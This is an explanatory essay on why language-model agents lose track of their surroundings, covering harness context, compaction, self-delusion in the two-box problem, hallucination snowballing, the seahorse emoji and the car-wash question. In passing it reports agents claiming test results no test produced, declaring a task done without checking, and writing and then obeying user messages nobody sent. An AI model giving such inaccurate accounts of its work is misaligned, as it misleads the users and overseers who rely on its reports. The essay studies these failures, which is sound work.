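# Why language-model agents lose track of their environment

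## What an agent can know about its surroundings

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task is over. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, and so do agents that browse the web or play video games. These agents can work for hours with little supervision, and they sometimes lose track of their environment. An agent may report a test result that no test produced, look for a file in its old location after it has moved, or repeat its own mistake as though it were the project's intended style. Recorded cases range from one wrong emoji in a chat answer to errors by an agent that managed a shop for weeks.

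Apart from what the model learned in training, an agent has only its *context*, which is all the text and images the model receives when it produces its next output. Ordinary software, called the *harness*, builds that context, runs the commands the model requests and stores any notes. What the agent can know about its surroundings therefore depends on what the harness includes in the context. In a long task, much of that is text the model wrote itself.

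### Renaming a file

Suppose a user opens a coding agent in a folder called "reports" and asks it to rename draft.txt to final.txt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request like this, and other agents work similarly.

Before the model does anything, the harness writes the context. It starts with general instructions, a list of tools the model may request (such as a shell for running commands or a web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, and a short message giving the current folder. The user's request goes last. Nothing has read the folder's contents yet, so the name draft.txt is in the context only because the user typed it.

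Software then converts the text into *tokens*, which are integers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the input, and the model computes again. The model produces a request to run a command in the same way as any other text, but in a format the harness recognises.

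Say the first output is a request to list the folder. The harness runs the command, gets back two names, draft.txt and notes.txt, and adds the request and the result to the context. Then it calls the model again with the whole updated context. This time the output is a request to rename the file, and the harness runs that too. A successful rename usually prints nothing, so the result it adds may be blank. On the third call the model produces an ordinary message, "I renamed the file", and the loop ends because the message contains no request for a tool.

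That last step doesn't check the sentence "I renamed the file" against the disk. In Codex, Bolin explains, a message to the user marks the work as complete, so this sentence would have ended the loop even if the rename had failed.

The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". A developer can have OpenAI's servers store the conversation and supply it again automatically, but this doesn't give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input every time. In *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) conclude that, because an agent's decisions build on one another while each call is independent, the context must include enough of the situation and its history for the model to respond correctly.

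### Who wrote what

Each message in the context is a *turn*, whether it comes from the user, the model or a tool. Providers' manuals often use "turn" for the whole sequence from a user's request to the final answer, but "exchange" is a clearer name for that longer unit.

All the turns reach the model as one long string, in which *role tags* show where each turn begins and who wrote it. These hidden markers open a message with the name of a role and close it at the end. Peleg Pelc and colleagues count four roles in current systems: system (the developer's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model) and tool. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, one reader printed a conversation with the open model Qwen 3 with its tags showing. Without the tags, the reader explained, the model would receive an instruction about being a cat, then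 "hello", then the rest, with no sign that this was a conversation, and it might well go on to write the user's side. The reader had often seen this happen with base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

The model therefore has to work out from its input which words are its own and which are not, and coding agents have occasionally written a user's message themselves and then obeyed it. The role tags don't fully identify the source, because a message tagged as the user's may hold a person's words, a line from the harness or the output of a command. Codex's harness, for example, writes a note about the current folder and gives it the user role. Anthropic's request format also puts tool results in user messages, according to *Thinking*, a page of the company's developer documentation. The provider's server can rearrange some of this before the model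 receives it.

A model that continues text will also continue a pattern in the text. Developers make use of this in *few-shot prompting*, which means putting worked examples in the context so that the model carries on in the same way. Take three lines:

> France: Paris
> Australia: Sydney
> Canada:

Suppose someone intends to list countries with their capitals for a model to continue, but mistakenly writes Sydney for Australia in the second line. If that line had said Canberra, the natural continuation for Canada would be Ottawa. With Sydney there, both finished lines fit a list of largest cities, so Toronto becomes a good guess. The model may still answer correctly when asked directly for the capital of Canada, because the wrong example changed what kind of list this looks like without removing the fact.

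An agent's history looks much like a few-shot prompt, with alternating commands and results. A model could therefore read those lines as examples, even though nobody meant them that way.

### What drops out of the record

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. A harness that keeps adding to the context will eventually fill the window. Codex adds to the context and avoids editing it, partly to save money, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only if the new context begins with exactly the old one. Bolin explains that when the current folder changes partway through a task, Codex appends a message with the new folder and leaves the old message where it was. The context then contains two statements of where the agent is, one of them out of date, and the model has to tell from their order which is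 current.

When the context window fills up, the usual solution is compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. On Anthropic's platform, Claude writes the summary, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own instructions for it when the default version drops something a later turn needs. Following this advice requires the developer to know beforehand what a later turn will need. OpenAI compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold the developer sets (200,000 in its sample code). It returns an encrypted item, so a user whose agent behaves oddly after compaction cannot read it to see what it still contains.

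Harnesses can also delete selectively. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears the oldest tool results first, on the grounds that Claude no longer needs file contents or search results after processing them. The setting replaces each result with a placeholder and, by default, keeps the request that produced it. In the renaming task, the agent would lose the folder listing but keep its request for the listing and its statement "I renamed the file."

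Then there is reasoning. A *thinking model* is one that its developers have trained to write out reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning is often longer than the answer. For some years the common practice was to throw it away once the user sent a new message. That is now changing, and the answer depends on the model:

- OpenAI leaves reasoning from earlier exchanges out of the context by default for models released before GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 models receive it by default.
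- Anthropic keeps it for Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5 and the whole Fable and Mythos lines. Older Opus and Sonnet models lose it, as do all Haiku models up to 4.5.
- The Chinese developer DeepSeek goes by tool use. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* has the server ignore the reasoning from an exchange in which the model called no tool, and requires developers to send it back if the model called one.

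Within a single exchange, the model generally keeps its reasoning from one tool call to the next, so the renaming agent would still have its reasoning from listing the folder when it renamed the file. That reasoning can be lost when the user sends a follow-up. Suppose the folder had held two drafts and the model had chosen the newer one by its date. If the user then asks "why that one?" and the reasoning is gone, the model has only the commands and its closing message to work from. It can still give a plausible reason, but that may not be the real one.

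Even a model that normally keeps its reasoning can lose it when the model changes. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that in such cases the server drops the reasoning without returning an error, and the new model answers without it. A router or a fallback after a refusal can switch models without any action by the developer's code.

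It is less clear how much dropping earlier reasoning hurts an agent's performance. OpenAI said in an older guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, that its models were trained to do best without the reasoning from earlier exchanges, as long as no tool was involved. But Peleg Pelc and colleagues report measurable differences in performance between simple agents that differ only in whether the history includes their reasoning. The newer defaults at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that both companies now see more use in keeping it.

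An agent can also fail to use information that is still in its context window, because models recall details from their context less accurately as the context grows. Anthropic calls this finding "context rot."

### The world, the record and what the model acts on

The true state of the environment, such as the files actually on the disk, can therefore differ from the record in the context. Both can also differ from what the model acts on, which is whatever picture of the situation its next output presupposes.

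*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes this using an older theory, the partially observable Markov decision process, which models an agent that has to act without seeing everything. At step *t* the environment is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent has a history *H<sub>t</sub>* of its goal, past actions and observations so far. An ideal agent would turn that history into a *belief state*, *b<sub>t</sub>* = P(*s<sub>t</sub>* | *H<sub>t</sub>*), which gives a probability for each state the environment might be in. It could then forget the rest of the history and still choose as well as possible.

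Most language-model agents keep no record of how certain they are about each fact. They have the history or a summary of it, and a summary tends to record a single best guess, so "draft.txt is probably the latest version" becomes "draft.txt is the latest version". Singh and colleagues trained one model to maintain a list of separate claims, each labeled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model to act on that list and the newest observation. In text-based games, a version built on a small Qwen3 model succeeded in 79.3% of tasks. The same base model scored 74.0% when trained to choose actions directly, and MEM1, a rival method that compresses the past into a short memory, scored 45.0%. Lost uncertainty is probably not the only reason MEM1 did badly, because the base model scored 65.3% with no extra training. MEM1's score is therefore weaker evidence that summaries omit what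 the agent needs than Singh and colleagues take it to be.

The gaps between world, record and working picture give three kinds of failure.

*Hallucinated context* is a message, tool result or event that the model treats as part of the record although it never occurred. For example, after the rename, the model might write that a new listing shows final.txt in place when nobody ran one. At first, the gap is between the record and what the model acts on. The harness then appends the model's output to the record, so on the next call the record contains the false statement, and the gap is between the record and the world.

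A *stale belief* is one that was once right or reasonable and that the agent keeps after the world or the evidence has changed. Peleg Pelc and colleagues note that an environment can change independently of the agent. For example, someone moves final.txt to an archive folder, no message about it enters the context, and the agent keeps using the old path. Checking the folder again may fix this. It is a worse sign if the agent's next command uses the old path even though a new listing without final.txt is in the context. Checking again will not help much in that case, because the agent already has the information.

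*Self-conditioning* is a model's increased tendency to make errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. For example, an agent renaming forty files by date might swap the day and month in the third name. Its record of what it did may be accurate and up to date, but that record now contains a wrong example, which makes another swap more likely in later commands. Listing the folder could make this worse, because it would put the wrong name in the context again.

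One explanation is that all these errors come from the lack of a body. On this view, people keep track of where they are because their senses and movements constantly correct them, even when they don't seek correction, while a language model has only descriptions of the world. If so, better notes and longer contexts can reduce the errors but not remove their cause. The case of an AI shopkeeper will test this explanation.

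## The two-box problem: when a model takes its own choice as evidence

An agent's context holds both the model's observations and its own guesses. If the model treats a guess as evidence about the world, it becomes more certain without having learned anything. This mistake is called *self-delusion*. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small puzzle to show that it can happen even to a model that has learned its training data perfectly.

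One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. In these records, every opened box contains a prize.

### Watching the expert and replacing the expert

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. When the expert opens box 1, the model can work out where the prize must be using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

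> P(prize in 1 | expert chose 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the chance that the expert would choose box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the chance that the expert would choose box 1 if it were not. This kind of update is called *conditioning*.

Now the model has to choose for itself without being told where the prize is. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and the choice goes into its context. If the model treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts with certainty that box 1 holds the prize, though the true chance is still ½. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one.

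The calculation goes wrong because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was and the model's choice did not. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's choice as an *intervention*, written do(choose 1). The *do-operator* marks an event that someone brought about from outside, so that its usual causes played no part. For example, umbrellas in the street are normally evidence of rain, but someone who has just handed out a hundred umbrellas can't use them to guess the weather. In the two-box calculation, the model was equally likely to choose box 1 wherever the prize was, so the same number replaces both the 1 and the 0:

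> P(prize in 1 | do(choose 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The model can still learn by opening the box, because the contents do depend on where the prize is. If it finds a frog, the prize is in the other box. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". A model that conditioned on its choice can't update on finding a frog, because it gave that outcome a probability of zero and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

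A model that treats its choice as an intervention should still update on the effects of that choice. If a host put the prize in whichever box the model named, naming box 1 should raise the model's probability that the prize is there to 1. To update correctly, the model therefore has to know what its choice causes. When a coding agent successfully renames a draft to final.txt, the rename causes final.txt to exist, but the agent's choice of draft is no evidence about which draft is newest.

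### An expert who is sometimes wrong

Ortega and colleagues note that the problem remains when the expert is fallible. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90% of the time, and that each choice is independent of the others once the location of the prize is fixed. The model now names a box several times in a row without opening either. If it conditions on its own choices, one choice of box 1 raises its belief that the prize is there to

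> (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and a second choice of box 1 raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. Each repeat multiplies the odds by nine.

| Times the model has chosen box 1 | Belief in box 1 when conditioning | Belief in box 1 when intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

The model is also likely to repeat its choices. After choosing box 1 once, it has an 82% chance of choosing it again (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In the long run it becomes nearly certain where the prize is and chooses that box about nine times in ten, exactly as an expert who knows the location would, but half the time it settles on the wrong box.

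If an expert who makes a mistake tends to repeat it, the choices aren't independent, so a second identical choice adds less evidence and belief stays closer to 0.9. The first jump, from 0.5 to 0.9, doesn't depend on the independence assumption.

One natural test of rationality would miss this error. A rational reasoner shouldn't be able to predict which way its own beliefs will move, and *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used that principle to show that language models' reasoning tends to strengthen whatever opinion they start with. The two-box model would pass this test because, from 0.9, its belief rises to 0.988 with a probability of 82% and falls back to 0.5 with a probability of 18%, which averages 0.9. The entrenchment that He and colleagues found is therefore a different fault.

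### When failure increases confidence

Ortega and colleagues tested whether feedback quickly corrects the model, using a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines. One of the five arms pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model imitates the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best, and after each pull it sees whether the arm paid out.

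When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs in the paper. In one, it pulled arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds, although it won only five rounds in total. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

Six runs are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the paper's probabilities. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when arm 3 is best as when another arm is. A pull of arm 3 is three times as likely to give no reward when another arm is best. A model that counts both its pull and the loss as evidence multiplies the odds by six and divides them by three, so each losing pull doubles the odds that arm 3 is best relative to any other arm. If the model treated its pull as an intervention, only the loss would count as evidence, and the same odds would fall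 to a third.

### When the error disappears

Self-delusion requires a fact that influenced the expert but that the model can't see. If the model can see where the prize is, its own choice adds no evidence, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues point out that the model's observations often reveal the fact even if nobody states it, in which case the error is small. For example, an agent that has just listed a folder's files with their dates doesn't need to infer from its own command which draft is newest.

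Where the fact stays hidden, the model has to learn only from the effects of its actions. Ortega and colleagues describe a way to train this, called *counterfactual teaching*. The model makes its own choice, which goes into its history. An expert who knows the answer then reveals what they would have chosen, and training raises the probability the model gives to that choice. Because the expert's choice never enters the history, the only choices there are the model's own uninformed ones, and the model learns that they carry no information about the prize.

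This method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. A recording can't do that, because if the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording has no continuation. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem and stressed that more recordings would not solve it.

A model can still learn to find things out from recordings if the expert in them does so. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation. The expert it imitated first changed each of five variables to see what it affected, then used the results to reach a goal. The agent learned to do the same and earned close to the best possible reward, even when success depended on a causal link that never appeared in training. Not knowing the link at the start did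 little harm because the expert's method uncovered it before it mattered. The two-box expert already knows where the prize is and never looks, so a model can't learn to look from that expert's records.

Ortega and colleagues compare treating one's actions as interventions to how the brain handles movement. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then account for the intended movement instead of mistaking it for an outside event. Researchers have suggested that this is why people can't tickle themselves. Role tags give a language model some of the same information by marking which turns are its own. But the model must also have learned not to treat its own guesses as evidence, and role tags don't guarantee that.

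Some models can also draw on an internal trace of what they were about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers forced Claude models to reply with a random word, then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident. When the researchers planted the concept of that word in the model's internal state from before the reply, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Planting the concept after the reply had no similar effect, so the model was evidently consulting its earlier state. This is somewhat like the brain's copy of a motor command. But it would not be enough to prevent self-delusion, because a model can correctly recall that it meant to say something even when what it said was a guess.

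### From boxes to text

Language models learn mostly from text whose writers knew things they didn't write down. Someone who types a command to rename draft2.txt as the final version has usually checked that it is the latest draft. If a model only guesses that it is the latest draft and writes the same command, its context will contain a line that, from a person, would be good evidence that they had checked.

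Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The context now names Maxwell as the author. In the training data, such statements mostly came from people who had reason to know, so the model continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper. This explains why a model sticks to an invented fact and elaborates on it, but not why it guessed instead of saying that it didn't know.

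Douglas and colleagues argue that a model can lose the delusion by training further on its own actions and their real results. In the two-box game, the model's own choices would win a prize only half the time, so a model trained on records of its own play would correctly predict a 50% chance of a prize after it chooses. If the training data mixed these records equally with the expert's and nothing distinguished the two, the model would predict 75% in both cases, which is too low for the expert and too high for itself. A reliable label for who made each choice would let it learn the correct probability for each.

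The researchers tested the idea on a simulated padlock with fifteen switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five changed at random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had set the last switches. A small model trained on these games predicted that its own attempts would open the lock too. They measured the gap between the model's predictions and the true chances, where zero would mean no delusion. Retraining the model on its own games, with failures marked as such, reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.18.

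The result is clearer because the retraining corrected what the model expected while barely raising its success rate at finding the code, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The expert games had still been useful, since a model trained only on random moves succeeded 0.05% of the time. Douglas and colleagues used only small models built for the game and leave full-scale language models to future work.

This remedy works only if the training data includes the real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is added to its training data without them, retraining will only confirm the model's delusions. A record that the guess of Maxwell was wrong would help, but a thousand more pages naming Maxwell would make the problem worse.

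Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which a model's action serves as evidence about what kind of player is acting. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first pick wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most of those who started with a diamond picked a heart later and lost. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, as if its later picks would be random, even though it would have followed a first diamond with two more.

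### Tests on language models

An experiment at Google comes close to the two-box problem. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer in a second message. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". When the second message contained no new information and the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence in that answer was almost exactly right, with an average error of 0.001. When the second message contained no new information but the first answer was visible, the model was overconfident by 0.210 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never changed its answer.

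This is what self-delusion predicts, since the only difference was whether the model could see its own choice. But in another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size, and the effect on how often it changed its mind vanished. The simple two-box account doesn't explain this. Gemma's behavior was the reverse of what the evidence justified, because another model's answer is weak evidence and its own answer is none. Kumaran and colleagues suggest a drive for self-consistency instead. Both could contribute, because a model might learn from human text that people tend to stand by answers they have given.

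They also checked whether the model was simply copying. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, they replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, but changed its own correct answer in only 8.8%. This agrees with Ortega and colleagues' point that the error fades when the truth is easy to see. But in a version with invented cities, the bias persisted even though the context listed every latitude the model needed. The model got only 76% of those questions right, so it wasn't using the list reliably, which suggests that facts in the context can still be hidden from the model in practice.

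Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 models a bandit problem with ten arms and a history in which one arm appeared many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it explored too little, sticking to the best arm it had tried. The histories came from a random procedure rather than the models' own choices, so the experiment shows copying but can't by itself establish self-delusion.

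Schmied and colleagues link this copying to a known fault in imitation learning. *Copycat* policies learn to repeat their previous action because, in the demonstrations, each action usually resembled the one before. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving system that learns to brake whenever its dashboard brake light is already on. The problem persists in robotics, where *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this family of faults "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

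### Models trained by reinforcement learning

The two-box argument applies most directly to a model trained only by imitation. Today's assistants also go through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to do what scored well. This is closer to the retraining that Douglas and colleagues recommend, which they expect to reduce self-delusion. But their proof requires the hidden fact to vary independently of the model's choice, and the training data to contain the true outcome. Coding tasks with automatic tests come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A human rater who can't tell whether Maxwell wrote the paper doesn't supply the true outcome, and might reward the confident answer.

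The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Schmied and colleagues found that it cut how often a model chose the most frequent action in its history from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repeats. GPT-4o and o1-preview had both been trained with reinforcement learning, but in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment they also stuck to their answers more when the answers were visible. Those models date from 2024, and the tasks were much simpler than an agent's work.

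Some newer training methods use an informed expert again. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews *on-policy self-distillation*, in which a model (the student) writes an answer and a copy of it that has seen the solution (the teacher) scores every token. This is very close to counterfactual teaching, because the student's own words stay in the history while the teacher shows what it would have written. It should therefore discourage the student from reading its own guesses as evidence. But a teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need to check anything, and Robert and Qader warn that the student can learn shortcuts that depend on information it won't have later.

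Training after the imitation stage seems to help models recognise their own text, which they would need to do to discount it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely models spread their probabilities over the next token. Chat-trained models were more certain when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, while a base model showed almost no difference. In the open model OLMo-3 32B, the effect first appeared when the model was trained on example conversations, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. It is unclear whether this helps against self-delusion. A model that recognises its own words could give them less weight as evidence, but G. and Lindsey measured greater confidence about the next token, not this discounting. They did not test agents, whose contexts mix the model's own text with files and tool results.

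## Errors within a single answer: the seahorse emoji and the car wash question

In the two-box problem, one choice in the context is enough to mislead a model. An answer enters the context token by token, so an early mistake can also cause more mistakes later in the same answer, even without tools or a long history. Chatbot users found an example in 2025 when they asked for the seahorse emoji. In 2026 they found another short question that most models got wrong, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, but that error has a different cause.

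### An emoji that doesn't exist

There is no seahorse emoji, but when users asked for one, models including GPT-5 and Claude often answered that it existed, printed a different emoji, acknowledged the mistake and tried again. In one reply, GPT-5 printed a unicorn, a dragon, merpeople, a shrimp and a horse before giving a jellyfish as its final answer.

In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), as quoted in the blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Theia Vogel suggests two reasons why models wrongly believe that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people believe it too, so models may have learned it from their writing. Or both models and people may reasonably assume it exists because Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, includes so many other sea animals. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

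That explains the "yes" but not the string of animals, which Vogel investigated with a technique called the *logit lens*. A model computes each token by passing a long list of numbers, a *vector*, through a stack of layers that each adjust it. After the last layer, an output step turns the vector into a token. The logit lens applies this step to the vector from a middle layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model is about to write.

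To write "hello", the model has to build a vector close to the one that the output step stores for "hello". According to Brian Huang's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the model builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji" for a seahorse emoji. This usually works for other emoji. For example, "fish" plus "emoji" lands close to the stored vector for the fish emoji, so the model prints a fish. But the output step has no stored vector for a seahorse emoji, and it still has to output an existing token.

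Suppose a model's vector has three numbers, standing for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji". After "Here is the seahorse emoji:" the vector is (1, 1, 2), with a 2 because an emoji is due next. The output step multiplies each number by the matching stored number and adds the results.

| Possible output | Stored numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
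| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |

The best match is a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, and the next two candidates tie. This is one reason a model might print a fish on one attempt and a horse on the next. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and some emoji take several tokens, but the difficulty is the same. Spicker (2026) calls it a vocabulary gap in *The Model Has No Seahorse*. A model can have a lot of information about seahorses and emoji but lack information about which symbols it can print.

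The wrong symbol, such as a fish, then becomes part of the input for the next token, so the model can detect that it isn't a seahorse and write that this is the wrong animal. But the context also contains the model's earlier statement that the emoji exists. If the model keeps relying on that statement, it builds the same vector again and outputs another similar emoji. Each failure is evidence that there is no seahorse emoji, but the model responds as if it had only picked the wrong symbol.

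Most of the evidence about this question comes from 2025 transcripts, so it is unclear how often models from late 2026 still get it wrong. The general pattern still occurs. Researchers edited the weights of Google's Gemma 4 models to stop them from repeating themselves in long lists of facts. In the larger versions, the remaining failures shifted toward endless self-correction over facts the models couldn't recall.

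### When the first word is wrong

With the seahorse, the model at least notices that something is off. In an earlier experiment, models instead made up facts to support a wrong first word. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number was prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college (none had)
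- whether a list of twelve one-way flights connected two cities (it never did).

To support a wrong answer, a model would have to make a specific false claim, such as giving the factors of a prime number. The questions take several steps to work out, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before writing out any steps. ChatGPT got 60% of the answers wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong.

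GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 was not a factor of 9,677. When Zhang and colleagues ran this check on all the false claims they found in the models' explanations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers named the effect *hallucination snowballing* because the first mistake leads the model to make others it would otherwise avoid.

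Results varied widely around the averages. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its false claims about flights but only 37% of its false factors, so many of its errors about prime numbers may have come from missing knowledge. GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its false factors. The right answer to every check in the prime-number set was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well. ChatGPT's low score suggests that it had no such tendency, but the experiment can't rule one out for GPT-4.

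Snowballing looks a lot like self-delusion, because the model's "no" was closer to a guess, but the model continued as if someone had already found a factor. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation. During training, a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes.

Working through a question before answering should help if the errors come from answering too early, and it did. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. Of the few wrong answers GPT-4 still gave, 95% contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately, since a mistaken step can mislead the model just as a mistaken first word can. Thinking models write out their steps by default, so they should get questions like these wrong much less often.

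Snowballing also seems to occur in longer factual answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), the smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, was 1.28 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the largest, with 8 billion, the ratio was 2.85. Some of this is due to difficult topics, where any claim is more likely to be wrong. Among answers that contained both kinds of claim, the ratios fell to 1.08 and 1.71. The ratio could be higher for the larger model even if it made fewer unsupported claims overall. These results also come from single answers; the running-sum experiment tests whether errors carry over from one turn to the next.

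### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all advised him to walk, even though he needed to bring the car to wash it.

People who ask whether to walk or drive somewhere usually want to know which is more convenient, and for 50 meters the answer is nearly always to walk. A model's *frame* is its working assumption about what kind of situation it is in. Here, the models used the frame of a short errand, which would have been right for buying coffee but leaves out the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* quotes a model that argued sensibly within this wrong frame, saying that starting the car, pulling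 out and finding a spot would take longer than walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the car wash question to each model through Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive", the correct answer. Over ten tries, five models were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. The five were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, which is close to the human result: 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same two options chose to drive.

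The written reasons suggest that some models got the answer right by luck. Perplexity's Sonar first chose to drive, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them pollutes more than driving. In ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose to walk every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require the car but still chose to walk. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later, undated poll of other models and newer versions, 36 of 49 models chose to walk. These included GLM-5, which had been right in eight of Wunderlich's ten runs.

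### How much the distance matters

A single answer doesn't reveal whether a model considered the car at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this by changing the distance. They took seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly, and asked about a car wash at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they asked the same about a coffee shop. Their score at distance *d* was

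> *s*(*d*) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favors walking. A score of 4.9, for example, makes walking about 134 times as likely as driving.

If a model simply applied the rule that the car must be there, its score for the car wash would be below zero and would not depend on the distance. In all seven models, though, the score fell gradually as the distance grew, just as it did for coffee, and the car wash only lowered it by a roughly constant amount:

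> *s*<sub>car wash</sub>(*d*) ≈ *s*<sub>coffee</sub>(*d*) + δ, where δ is negative

| Model | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee score at 10 m | Starts to favor driving to the car wash at | Starts to favor driving for coffee at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

So the models took some account of the car, but the short distance had more influence on six of the seven. GPT-OSS-120B was the exception only because it barely favored walking 10 meters for coffee. Under Wunderlich's slightly different conditions, the same model chose to drive in one of ten runs.

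These measurements also distinguish the car wash error from snowballing. Li and colleagues read the probabilities before the model had written any answer, so the preference for walking must have come from the question rather than from defending an earlier word. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model had already written "yes" or "no" when it invented facts to support that answer, and it often rejected those facts when the first word was gone. The two errors can still occur together, because a model that writes "walk" due to the wrong frame may then invent support for that answer.

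The seahorse error probably involves both as well. Sea animals tend to have emoji, and this familiar pattern makes the model likely to answer "yes". That "yes" then stays in the context and keeps the model searching for the emoji.

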